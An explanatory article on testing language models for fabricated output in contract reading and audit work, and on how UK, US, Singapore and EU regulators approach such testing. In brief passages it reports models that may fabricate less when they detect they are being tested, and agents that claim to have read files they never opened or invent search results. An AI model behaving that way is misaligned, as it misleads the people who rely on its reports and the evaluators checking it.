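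| Model | Accuracy | Absent clauses reported as present | Present clauses missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.6% | 19.1% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.3% | 11.8% | 11.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 87.5% | 13.4% | 10.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.0% | 7.7% | 18.0% |

The accuracy figures are within four percentage points of each other, but Gemini 3 Flash reported nonexistent clauses about two and a half times as often as Llama 3.3 70B, and Llama missed four times as many real ones. Newer models have replaced these, but the trade-off is likely to recur. A wholesaler that wanted to avoid invented payment terms might choose Llama and accept more replies of "not stated" when the terms are in fact stated.

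### Setting the pass mark from costs

Suppose that a clerk needs $15 worth of time to read a contract whenever the system abstains, and that a wrong payment term costs $600 on average in late-payment interest, lost discounts and time spent sorting it out. If a is the share of contracts on which the system abstains and e the share it gets wrong, using it is cheaper than reading every contract by hand when

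15a + 600e < 15

If the system abstains on 10% of contracts, e has to be below 2.25%, and if it abstains on 40%, below 1.5%. The wholesaler also needs a limit on unnecessary abstentions, say 5% of ordinary contracts. The calculation leaves out the price of the system, which would lower the acceptable error rate, and the clerks' own mistakes, which would raise it.

At these costs, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 1 − 15/600, or 97.5%. The wholesaler can put this threshold in the prompt, as an open rubric does, but still has to measure whether the model follows it.

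An average cost is misleading if a few contracts are much larger than the rest. A wrong term in a $5 million contract could cost far more than $600, so it makes sense for clerks to read the largest contracts regardless of the test result.

### How many contracts are enough

A test without errors does not prove that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of no errors in n independent contracts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

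p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Contracts tested without an error | 95% upper limit on the error rate | Errors still possible in 1,000 contracts |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 30 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 |

In a random sample of 300 contracts, one error gives an upper limit on the error rate of about 1.6%, two give 2.1% and three give 2.6%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 2.25%, the wholesaler can therefore accept at most two errors.

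The three harder groups need their own limits. If 4% of the wholesaler's contracts have no payment period, the random sample will contain about twelve of them, and twelve clean results would leave an upper limit of about 22%. The additional 100 unanswerable contracts would lower that limit to 3% if they were also clean. The lower limit matters because a system that invented a payment period in 20% of such contracts would produce eight fabrications per 1,000 contracts overall.

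These limits assume the cases are independent, but contracts often share a template. If the 300 contracts came from 20 templates and the system always succeeded or failed on a whole template, the wholesaler would in effect have tested only 20 cases, and a test with no failures would leave an upper limit of 14%. The sample should therefore cover many suppliers. The wholesaler also needs fresh contracts for the final run, because a team that rewrites the prompt after each failure will eventually fit the prompt to the test contracts.

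### Repeated attempts

Two systems that each read 95% of contracts correctly on a single attempt can differ in pass^8, the share of contracts read correctly on all eight attempts. A system with an independent 5% chance of failing on each attempt at any contract would have a pass^8 of 66% (0.95⁸), while one that always misread the same 5% of contracts and always read the rest correctly would have a pass^8 of 95%.

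Real systems are somewhere in between, because some causes of error stay the same from one attempt to the next. The model's weights and the prompt don't change, and the prompt may contain a misleading clause. Other errors come from random choices between tokens and can disappear on a second run.

The difference between random and repeated errors matters if the wholesaler plans to run every contract twice and have a clerk review disagreements. This would catch many of the random errors but none that produce the same wrong answer both times.

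### Humanity's First Exam

In *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026), Google researchers tested how consistently models answer simple questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They wrote 544 questions in 136 groups of four, each with one original question and three close variants. They ran 18 models six times on every question, without tools.

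The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their calculated chance of answering all four questions in a group correctly on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in a row, averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. If errors had been independent, that chance would have been only about 60%, based on the average single-try score of 96.9%.

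GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of questions correctly on a single try and 97.5% correctly on four tries in a row. If its errors had been independent, the second figure would have been 91.5%, so nearly all its errors were on questions that it got wrong every time. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in the four-try score came from questions that a model failed in all six runs, and the rest came from questions that it sometimes answered correctly.

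The variants revealed weaknesses that repetition alone would have missed. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the groups with any failure had failures on only one question. In one group on spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three questions caused few errors.

The scores should not be read as error rates for office work, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had failed, and mistakes in interpreting images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. On groups without images, the nine best models scored 83% to 97% by the strict measure. Most of the errors were ordinary ones, such as miscounting, but in 8% of the wrong answers the model had answered the familiar version of a question or accepted a false premise. That kind of error is directly relevant to contracts, where a model might read "no earlier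 than 30 days after the invoice" as the usual "within 30 days".

If the wholesaler will run each contract only once in practice, a one-pass test gives a fair estimate of the error rate. But one pass can't distinguish random errors from repeated ones, or show whether a small change in wording would change the answer. The wholesaler should therefore run each test contract at least four times and add variants with a different supplier name, clause order or number of days. These extra runs do not increase n in the 3/n rule, because they are not new contracts.

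### Comparing repeated answers

The wholesaler has an answer key for 600 contracts but not for the other 19,400. Several methods can flag suspicious answers without a key, and the simplest is to compare repeated answers, as Kalai and colleagues did in their consistency check. Semantic entropy turns the amount of disagreement into a number. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sampled ten answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning, so that "45 days" and "payment is due in 45 days" count as one answer. If pₖ is the share of answers in group k, then

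semantic entropy = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Suppose that six of ten answers give 30 days, three give 45 and one gives 60. The semantic entropy is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

The score ranges from 0, when all ten answers have the same meaning, to 2.30, when all ten differ in meaning. The wholesaler could send every contract that scores above, say, 0.5 to a clerk.

The result depends on how the software groups the answers. Farquhar and colleagues describe a false alarm in which the software treated full dates and years alone as different answers. For payment terms, grouping different answers together is more dangerous, because "30 days from the invoice" and "30 days from the end of the month" look alike but can differ by weeks. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Li and Du, 2026) adds that common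 grouping methods are sensitive to the order in which the software processes the answers.

Researchers usually measure such detectors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 in the 2024 experiments, on models that are now old. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the bank BNY, reports only 0.48 to 0.62 for semantic entropy with GPT-5.4 on seven question sets, some of them financial. A score based on the model's token probabilities did better on all seven, at 0.56 to 0.81.

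Semantic entropy often failed because the model gave the same wrong answer every time. Pawar and colleagues found that in 39% to 99% of hallucination cases, depending on the dataset, all the sampled answers had the same meaning, so the entropy was zero. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that, in four small open models, semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples and 0.36 to 0.54 on errors that the model repeated in every sample. Larger models made fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones, which suggests that this method becomes less useful as models improve.

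No detector is clearly best for all purposes. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 methods on 17 datasets, and the best method changed with the task and the model. On answers based on retrieved documents, the closest match to contract work, semantic entropy scored 0.51 to 0.61. SAPLMA, a classifier trained on the model's internal activity, scored 0.70 to 0.78, but it needs labelled examples and access to the model's weights, which a customer of a commercial chatbot does not have.

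### Checking the answer against the contract

A simple program can search the contract for the clause the system quoted. This catches an invented clause however often the model repeats it. The program can also confirm that the number of days appears in the quotation.

Checking a quotation against the contract cannot establish that the model chose the right clause. Suppose the question is how long a customer has to pay an invoice. Schedule B allows 45 days, but the system always answers "30 days" and quotes clause 8, which gives the customer 30 days to dispute an invoice. The program accepts the answer because the quoted words are in the contract and the number matches. Semantic entropy would also miss the error, since it is zero when the answer never varies. The answer key would expose the error on the first run.

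A second language model could look for mistakes of this kind, provided it receives the contract. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested three models as judges with and without the source documents. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound items it leaves alone. The judges scored 0.57 to 0.59 without the source, close to the 0.5 expected from chance, and 0.78 to 0.80 with it. Their scores were similar within each condition, although the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest.

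In one example, a system replied that the cost of adding a second floor to a house could not be determined from the passages it had retrieved. The judge found nothing wrong with this reply until it received the passages, one of which gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. Judges therefore need to see the source to recognise when a system has declined to answer unnecessarily, as well as when it has invented something.

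Kumar and colleagues also found that a judge given only the most relevant 11% of a source caught 98% of the errors it caught with the whole source. The wholesaler should be careful about applying this to contracts, because the passages most similar to "30 days to pay" might include clause 8 but leave out an amendment that changed the period.

Even a judge with a balanced accuracy of 0.78 leaves a clerk with many answers to check. If it catches 78% of wrong terms and clears 78% of right ones, then among 1,000 answers with 20 errors it will catch about 16 errors, miss about 4, and send about 216 correct answers to the clerk.

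### How far to trust a model judge

Model judges often agree well with people. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), three judges agreed with human annotators on 80% to 95% of claims, depending on the judge and the annotator. *DocScope* (2026) measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. The best of five judges scored 0.88, and the others scored 0.77 to 0.79.

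When errors are rare, a lenient judge can still agree with human labels most of the time. In *EJAI* (2026), GPT-4o agreed with human labels on 90.0% of claims, slightly more often than the human raters agreed with each other. But it flagged only 3.8% of the claims as unsupported, compared with 9.5% of the human labels. A judge that approved everything would have matched about 90.5% of those labels. GPT-6 Astra agreed with human labels on 85.1% of claims and flagged 13.5%. The wholesaler should therefore use its 600 labelled contracts to measure what share of the known errors a judge catches.

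A second model is more likely to catch a repeated error if its mistakes differ from the first model's. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B had repeated one. Adding a classifier based on a second model's internal activity also improved the detection of repeated errors in every comparison they made.

However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models, even at high reasoning effort, repeated nearly all the confident errors of Jev, a different type of judge. A second model from another developer is still worth trying, but if both misread clause 8 the same way, their agreement will make the error look more credible.

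### Objections to testing before use

A model's training data may include the test questions. This is a serious problem for public contracts, including those that Lincoln and colleagues took from American company filings, but less so for the wholesaler's private ones. The wholesaler can also check for memorization by changing figures in the test copies. If the original contract allows 45 days and the test copy allows 52, an answer of "45 days" suggests that the model memorized the original. Kelly and colleagues keep 432 of their 544 questions private to keep them out of training data. The wholesaler should also keep its answer key private, and make sure that the supplier's terms prohibit training on the contracts it submits.

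A model might also fabricate less when its input contains signs of a test, such as a file named "unanswerable_14". The wholesaler can remove obvious signs by using normal file names and the same prompt and software as in daily work. After the launch, it can mix contracts with known answers into the daily batches and compare the error rate on them with the rate in the pre-launch test. A comparison using 100 hidden contracts would reveal a large difference but could not reliably distinguish an error rate of 1% from one of 3%.

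Approval can become out of date without any action by the customer. While Kelly and colleagues were preparing their study, Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and redirected requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A newer version can also be worse at some settings. On Kelly and colleagues' strict measure, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4% to GPT-6 Astra's 83.4% at very high reasoning effort, but 74.3% to 80.9% at low effort. The wholesaler should stay on one model version where the supplier allows it, and repeat the test after any change. Repeating the test takes much less work than the first run because the answers already exist, though the wholesaler should replace some of the contracts each time so that the prompt does not become fitted to them.

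Users may ask for something the test didn't cover. A buyer might ask whether the company can withhold payment for a late delivery, which requires legal judgement as well as reading. The wholesaler can prevent much of this by giving staff a form with fixed fields instead of a chat window. It would have to treat legal questions as a new task and test them separately.

The contracts can also change, for example if the wholesaler buys a competitor whose suppliers use different templates. Clerks can watch for this by checking 100 randomly chosen answers a month against the contracts. If they found no errors in a year, and neither the system nor the mix of contracts had changed, the upper limit on the error rate would fall to about 0.25%.

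## What regulators and standard setters ask to be tested

A food wholesaler can set its own pass mark for a system that reads contracts, because it pays for most of the mistakes. Investors and lenders rely on audits they had no part in, which gives regulators a reason to ask how a firm tested its tools. The UK Financial Reporting Council's guidance of 30 March 2026 is the most detailed document for auditors, but it sets no accuracy figure. Most other rules that apply to invented output in finance don't set one either, but they differ in who must test and what happens if nobody does.

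### Three ways a tool can damage an audit

The FRC wrote the guidance for the central teams that build tools at audit firms, with help from a working group that included eight of those firms. The guidance divides the risks to audit quality into three categories.

The FRC lists five faults that a tool's output may have: hallucinations, omissions, distortions, faulty reasoning and inconsistencies. It reserves "hallucination" for information that the model has fabricated. In an agent, the model that coordinates the work may also invent a conclusion and attribute it to another part of the system. For example, it might report that a search of the bank records confirmed a payment when the search returned nothing. Small errors can also grow as one component passes its output to the next.

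Sound output can still mislead an auditor who misuses it. In the FRC's example, a tool checks contracts for leases and summarises the relevant sections. An auditor who takes this for a summary of the whole contract may never look for other obligations. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet* gives an example closer to use outside a tool's intended task, in which somebody relies on plausible output from a tool designed for a different task. The FRC classes this as misuse, so the remedy is mainly training and rules about when to use the tool. The web version of the factsheet warns at the top that an AI tool converted it from a PDF and that no human has verified the result.

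In the remaining category, a firm's method fails to meet auditing standards even when the tool works and the auditor follows instructions. For example, a model might examine all 5,000 of a client's invoices where an auditor would have examined 50, but its finding on each invoice may be weaker evidence than an auditor's inspection. The method is flawed if it treats the two as equally strong.

### Four groups of mitigation

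The FRC groups the measures against deficient output under system design and development, certification, staff education and governance, and human review and oversight. Firms use professional judgement to decide how much to do under each heading.

Good design gives the model less opportunity to invent. A firm can split a long task into steps, send calculations to a calculator, have a program reject answers that cite no source, or ask a second model to review the first. The FRC is more cautious about fine-tuning, which can worsen performance on other tasks and undermine a firm's reliance on the supplier's testing of the original model.

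Certification is a firm's approval of a tool for a particular use, so approval for translating documents wouldn't cover reading contracts. A firm would normally examine a tool's inputs and internal logic as well as its results. But suppliers of language models may not disclose their training data, so testing the output matters more. The FRC suggests testing ordinary, unusual and diverse cases, as well as cases aimed at known weaknesses such as overconfidence. Firms may certify a tool again after an update, a change of use, a performance problem or a set period. They may also let a few teams try a tool before full certification, often while those teams still complete the conventional procedure.

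Staff need to know when a tool is suitable and how to question its output. A firm can let auditors write their own prompts or limit them to a library of tested prompts. The FRC lists circumstances that favour tighter control, including narrow testing, results that change with the wording of the prompt, and errors that reviewers do not reliably notice.

Human reviewers should be able to recognise a deficient answer, so some tasks need a specialist. Reviewers can form an independent view and compare it with the output. With an agent, a person may also have to approve certain actions or check intermediate results before the work continues.

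### Board minutes

In the first of the FRC's two worked examples, an imaginary audit firm uses a model to summarise a client's board minutes, so that auditors can concentrate on the passages most likely to reveal a risk. The tool works as follows:

1. Software divides the minutes into sections and gives each one a fixed label.
2. The model summarises each meeting separately.
3. It reads all the minutes together for themes that no single meeting reveals.
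4. It combines the results into one summary and cites the labelled section behind each point.

The firm's specialists write the prompts, which tell the model to include a matter when in doubt and to add nothing that isn't in the minutes. They test the tool on minutes from companies of different sizes and sectors, and revise the prompts when they find deficiencies.

The FRC expects the citations to make fabrication less likely. They may, but a model can also cite the wrong passage, as Gemini 3 Flash did for about half of its otherwise correct entries in the FinBalance sample. The citations are more clearly useful to the reviewer, who can go straight to the cited section and check whether it supports the summary.

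The auditor must still read the minutes, so if the summary omits a lawsuit the board discussed in June, the auditor may still find it. The firm considered building a more complex system that might have made this reading unnecessary, but doubted that current models could consistently reach the required quality.

### Contracts for revenue testing

The other example is a tool that selects contracts for auditors to test. The model extracts terms that might cause a company to record revenue wrongly, such as refunds and contingent payments. It then evaluates the terms that need interpretation, such as those that determine whether control of the goods passes to the customer over time. An ordinary program turns the results into a risk score for each contract, and auditors test every contract above a set score.

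Auditors review whether the overall result fits their understanding of the client and answer questions when the tool flags uncertainty, but nobody checks the model's classification of each contract. The FRC therefore regards performance in testing as a good proxy for performance in use. The test set includes contracts from different sectors, contracts with unusual terminology, and some deliberately ambiguous ones to see whether the model refers them to a person.

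This design can catch a fabricated term but miss an omission. If the model invents a refund clause, the contract's score rises and an auditor is more likely to read it. If the model overlooks the test-run condition at the back of the packaging-machine contract, the score may stay low and the contract may never be read. The FRC asks auditors to stay alert, while testing the selected contracts, for signs that the tool has misjudged others, but the selected contracts offer little evidence of what it missed. Reading a small random sample of the rejected contracts would check for omissions more directly. The example doesn't include such a sample, though the FRC notes that its examples leave out some measures a real firm might need.

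### Why the FRC sets no accuracy figure

The same error rate can be acceptable for one use and unacceptable for another. The imaginary firm doesn't require perfect accuracy from the board-minutes tool because auditors read the minutes anyway. The FRC says the firm would have tolerated fewer errors if they didn't.

A simple calculation, which is not in the guidance, shows how a firm might trade testing against review. Suppose that a tool gets a share m of its answers wrong and that reviewers catch a share r of those errors. The share of answers that remain wrong is

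m × (1 − r)

If the firm wants at most 1% of final outputs to be wrong and reviewers catch 80% of errors, the tool can be wrong up to 5% of the time. Without review, it can be wrong at most 1% of the time. By the rule for tests without errors, the firm would need about 60 test cases, all answered correctly, to support the 5% figure and about 300 to support the 1% figure.

The trade-off is less simple in practice because r is not fixed. In the simulation described earlier, reviewers who believed that a drafter rarely made errors looked up fewer sources. Good test results could have the same effect on auditors. A firm that shortens its reviews after a successful test might then lose protection both because the reviews are shorter and because the reviewers are more trusting.

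Another reason the FRC gives for flexibility is that an imperfect tool may still reduce the risk of a wrong audit opinion by more than the procedure it replaces. Suppose that 50 of a client's 1,000 contracts carry a high risk of misstatement, and that auditors have time to test 60. A random sample of 60 would contain about three of the risky ones. A tool that missed ten of the 50 and raised 20 false alarms would also flag 60 contracts, of which 40 would be risky. A rule that banned any tool with a 20% miss rate would leave these auditors worse off, unless they already had a better way to choose contracts.

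Many outputs are also hard to score. Two competent auditors could summarise the same minutes differently, so the percentage of summaries marked correct would depend on how strict the marker was. The FRC recommends structured criteria for such tests. According to DataSnipper, which sells audit software, the FRC may issue separate guidance on judging qualitative output. The FRC also planned to review the use of generative AI at the eight largest UK firms later in 2026.

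### How the profession responded

Accountants mostly welcomed the framework and asked for more help in applying it. *How helpful is FRC's guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026), from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), quotes Daniel Clark, who chairs the institute's technology board. Clark expected misuse of sound output to be the hardest risk to manage, and said he was disappointed that automation bias got only one paragraph. The FRC in fact mentions the bias in several places, though always briefly, and it advises firms to teach ways of avoiding it without describing any.

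Ian Pay, the institute's head of data analytics, pointed out that smaller firms lack the teams of technology and methodology specialists that the guidance assumes. They depend on outside suppliers, and Clark wanted advice on what to ask those suppliers. RPC's *The risks and rewards of AI* describes this problem as unresolved, because independent assurance over third-party products may be hard to obtain in such a new market. Audit firms also need to know where a developer's responsibility ends. A small firm that can't inspect a product or afford a large test could follow the guidance only by reviewing nearly everything, which would remove much of the reason to buy it.

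Konrad Bukowski-Kruszyna of the accounting firm RSM UK, who belonged to the FRC's working group, told ICAEW that no developer can guarantee the right output every time, because users can supply too many different inputs. He recommends building a rules-based tool alongside the model when the task is to analyse data. Such a tool suits calculations and matching, but rules can't be used to judge whether a summary omits something important.

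Kingsley Napley's *Navigating Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls the mitigations a useful checklist and advises firms to compare their practice with it. In ACCA's *AI-related risks in audit*, lawyers from the same firm go further and suggest treating alignment with the guidance as a compliance priority. The FRC describes the guidance as a codification of good practice and a "conceptual foundation" for its future work, so the lawyers' advice is a prediction about how the regulator will use it. The lawyers also describe a draft ethics statement that the UK accountancy bodies issued for consultation in June 2026. The draft tells accountants to validate inputs and outputs, and warns of a conflict of interest when a firm reviews the output of a system it helped to design.

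More guidance followed in the autumn. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) published advice on AI in financial reporting and audits (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA issues AI guidance for financial statement auditors*). In November, the FRC issued guidance on how audit firms can stay independent of their clients when they use technology (Umesh, 2026, *FRC issues guidance on AI use and auditor independence*).

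### American bank supervisors

Banks have long had to manage the risk that a mathematical model is wrong or used for the wrong purpose. On 17 April 2026 the three federal bank regulators replaced their main guidance on the subject, which dated from 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) states that using a model beyond its intended purpose adds uncertainty and risk, and that sound practice involves further analysis of the new use. Validation, a check that the model performs as expected, generally comes before first use. If an urgent business need makes that impossible, the bank should tell the relevant people about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use.

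A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because these systems are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still applies to the purpose-built XGBoost system for card fraud described earlier, because it is a statistical model. It doesn't apply to general-purpose models that rate the same transactions, even though the ones that Tan and colleagues tested did far worse.

The regulators still expect each bank's own risk management to determine the controls for such systems and any other tools that the guidance doesn't cover. Even for the models it does cover, they won't criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, which they consider most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. But they can act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law.

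The American Banker opinion article *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that the regulators left generative AI out of the guidance because it changes too quickly for a fixed framework. That explanation agrees with the footnote, but it is a better argument against detailed technical rules than against the guidance's broad principles. The principles of stating a model's purpose, testing the model for that purpose and retesting when the purpose changes would apply to any model.

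The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that it plans to issue a request for information on banks' use of generative and agentic AI. By June, examiners had begun to ask about AI during routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks. Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that in September their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners.

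A later framework from the OCC (2026) helps examiners evaluate banks' use of what it calls "Super Intelligence", including agents, in credit decisions, payments, fraud detection and other ordinary business. Its components include a defined purpose and permitted use, extensions to model-risk management, testing and performance monitoring. American supervisors therefore still address these systems, despite the April exclusion.

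### Voluntary testing in the United States, Singapore and Britain

The US standards institute NIST addresses fabrication more directly than the bank regulators do. Its 2024 profile on generative AI suggests that organisations verify the sources and citations in a system's output before deployment and during use. It also warns against drawing conclusions about a system's abilities from narrow or anecdotal tests. The profile is voluntary and sets no maximum error rate.

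In 2025, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary draft kit for testing finished applications. It lists four risks: hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to hostile prompts.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's financial regulator, proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025. The proposal covers generative AI and agents as well as older kinds of model. Financial institutions would keep an inventory of their AI uses, assess how much each one matters, and apply controls to match, including testing before deployment and monitoring afterwards. Unlike the American guidance of April 2026, the proposal would apply the same principles to a chatbot and a credit-scoring model.

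The UK Financial Conduct Authority launched its AI live testing in 2025. Firms can apply to try systems that are nearly ready for customers, with the regulator's support. Taking part is voluntary and does not amount to approval of the product. A live trial can reveal questions and documents that nobody thought to include in a laboratory test. However, it exposes real customers to errors, so it works better after a pre-deployment test than instead of one.

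### How the EU divides the duties

The EU's AI Act distinguishes between the company that makes a general-purpose model and the company that applies it to a specific purpose. The model's maker must document it and tell firms that build on it what it can and can't do. Makers of the most capable models must also evaluate them and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks to the public. These duties began to apply in August 2025. They do not require the maker to test the model on every job a customer might give it.

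The Act places heavier duties on systems with a high-risk purpose. In finance, these purposes are mainly assessing individuals' creditworthiness, and assessing risks and setting prices for their life and health insurance. The Act exempts fraud detection from the credit category, and its list does not include bookkeeping, audit or the wholesaler's contract reader. A system that scored the bicycle shop owner's application for a personal loan would be high-risk, but one that assessed only the shop as a company would not.

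Suppose a bank repurposes a general-purpose chatbot to score personal loan applications. Under the Act, the bank becomes the system's provider and takes on the same duties as a company that builds such a system. Before the system goes into use, the bank must test it against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that suit this purpose. The bank must define both before testing, and the Act doesn't specify what the thresholds should be. The bank must also state the system's accuracy in the instructions.

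Under the Act as passed in 2024, the high-risk duties in credit and insurance were to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. The date matters less to accountants than the list of high-risk purposes, because an invented journal entry would fall outside the high-risk rules on either date.

| Regime | Who tests | What | When | Standard | If the result is poor |
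|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRC guidance, UK audit | Audit firm | A tool in a particular use | Before certification, and again after important changes | Firm's judgement | Redesign, more review or no certification |
| Federal Reserve guidance, with two other US regulators | Bank or an outside party | Statistical models and non-generative AI | Generally before first use | Bank's own limits | Adjust or rebuild the model |
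| NIST profile, US | Any organisation | Generative AI, including its citations | Before deployment and during use | No fixed figure | Organisation decides |
| Singapore's draft testing kit | Application developer | Application built on a language model | Before launch | Developer's own | Developer decides |
| Singapore's proposed financial guidelines | Financial institution | AI, including generative AI | Before deployment and during use | In proportion to risk | Fix or restrict; may affect the supervisor's view |
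| UK live testing | Firm, with the regulator's support | A system close to launch | During a limited live trial | Measures suited to the trial | Change or stop the trial |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Provider, which may be the bank | System for its stated purpose | Before sale or first use | Thresholds the provider sets in advance | Correct it or keep it out of use; fines for breaches |

### EY's proposed limits

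*Managing hallucination risk in LLM deployments at the EY organization*, a January 2026 paper by Shoeibi, DeGange and colleagues, who work for EY, describes how the Big Four firm could control invented output and includes the firm's own figures. The paper is EY's description of a proposed system, not independent evidence of what its staff do.

In the proposed procedure, the system retrieves relevant documents, drafts an answer from them, separates the answer into individual claims and checks each claim against the evidence. If the evidence is weak or a source is missing, the system abstains or refers the answer to a person. The paper also gives limits for three lines of business, which it labels as examples and hypothetical:

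| Service | Unsupported claims | Other limits |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | Fewer than 1 per 1,000 outputs | Source information in at least 98% of outputs; correction within 24 hours |
| Tax | At most 5 per 1,000 | Human review of flagged outputs within 12 hours; calibration error below 2% |
| Consulting | At most 10 per 1,000 | Source information in at least 90% of outputs |

These limits are more useful than a promise to minimise hallucination, because somebody could check whether EY meets them. For audit, a tester would need about 3,000 independent outputs, with no unsupported claims in any of them, to be 95% confident that the rate was below 1 in 1,000. The paper also doesn't define an output. This matters because one unsupported claim in 1,000 single-sentence answers is a much higher rate per claim than one in 1,000 memos with forty claims each.

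The paper's sourcing limits also conflict with its principle, "if it isn't sourced, it isn't shipped". The 98% requirement would let 20 of every 1,000 audit outputs go out without source information, and the consulting limit would allow 100 of every 1,000 consulting outputs. Including a source is also not enough, because the source may be fabricated. EY Canada's article on loyalty schemes cited a McKinsey report that does not exist.

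The paper's reference list has similar problems. A passage on using knowledge graphs to guide a model cites a mathematics paper, "The Extended Paley-Wiener Theorem over the Hardy-Sobolev Spaces". The entry for the EU AI Act gives its number as 2024/1234 instead of 2024/1689. It is unclear from the paper whether AI was involved, but the checks that Shoeibi and colleagues recommend for model output would have caught both errors.

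### What governments test before release

Government testing of the most capable models has concentrated on dangers other than fabrication. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have mainly examined whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and how well the models' safeguards work. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models names four systemic risks for developers to assess (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation), and none of them covers a fabrication such as an invented invoice.

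Some of this work could be relevant to fabrication. A test for loss of control may record whether an agent reports its actions honestly, which bears on the agents that claimed to have read files they never opened. But a good result would be little evidence of how often the model invents payment terms when a schedule is missing. A government laboratory doesn't have the wholesaler's contracts, prompt or software, so an accountant shouldn't treat a government test before release as evidence that a model is fit for accounting work.

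### Fixed limits or judgement

Supporters of binding limits can argue that a firm testing a tool it has spent millions on wants to certify it. "Professional judgement" gives a regulator little to enforce until an audit has already gone wrong. A published limit would let clients compare firms and would give a cautious technical team a reason to refuse approval. It would also help small firms, which can't easily work out an acceptable error rate themselves.

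The FRC's board-minutes example shows why this concern is reasonable. The imaginary firm runs initial tests, uses the errors it finds to decide how much human review to require, and then takes that review into account when setting its tolerance for certification. Adding review to compensate for a weak tool is sensible, but the same sequence would let a firm that dislikes its test results relax the pass mark and rely on a review that auditors later rush.

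A single legal limit would also have problems. If a regulator allowed inventions in at most 1% of answers, a contract reader that often made up missing payment periods could still pass, because few of the wholesaler's contracts omit the payment period. A supplier could also improve its score by choosing easy test documents, or by having the system abstain on anything difficult. A regulator could address these problems with separate limits for missing and contradictory information, and a limit on unnecessary abstentions. It would then have to write such rules for board minutes, contracts, tax advice and every other use, and revise them as models change.

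It is therefore better to choose the number according to the tool's use, but firms should have to choose it before they see the results. The EU's rule for high-risk systems comes closest to this, and a similar rule for audit tools would not require the FRC to set any accuracy figure. A firm would record the intended use, the test documents, the acceptable rate of each kind of error and the amount of review it assumes. If the tool failed, the firm could add review or narrow the use, but it would have to record the change and retest the tool on new documents. An inspector could then compare the results with the original limit and ask why the firm had changed it.
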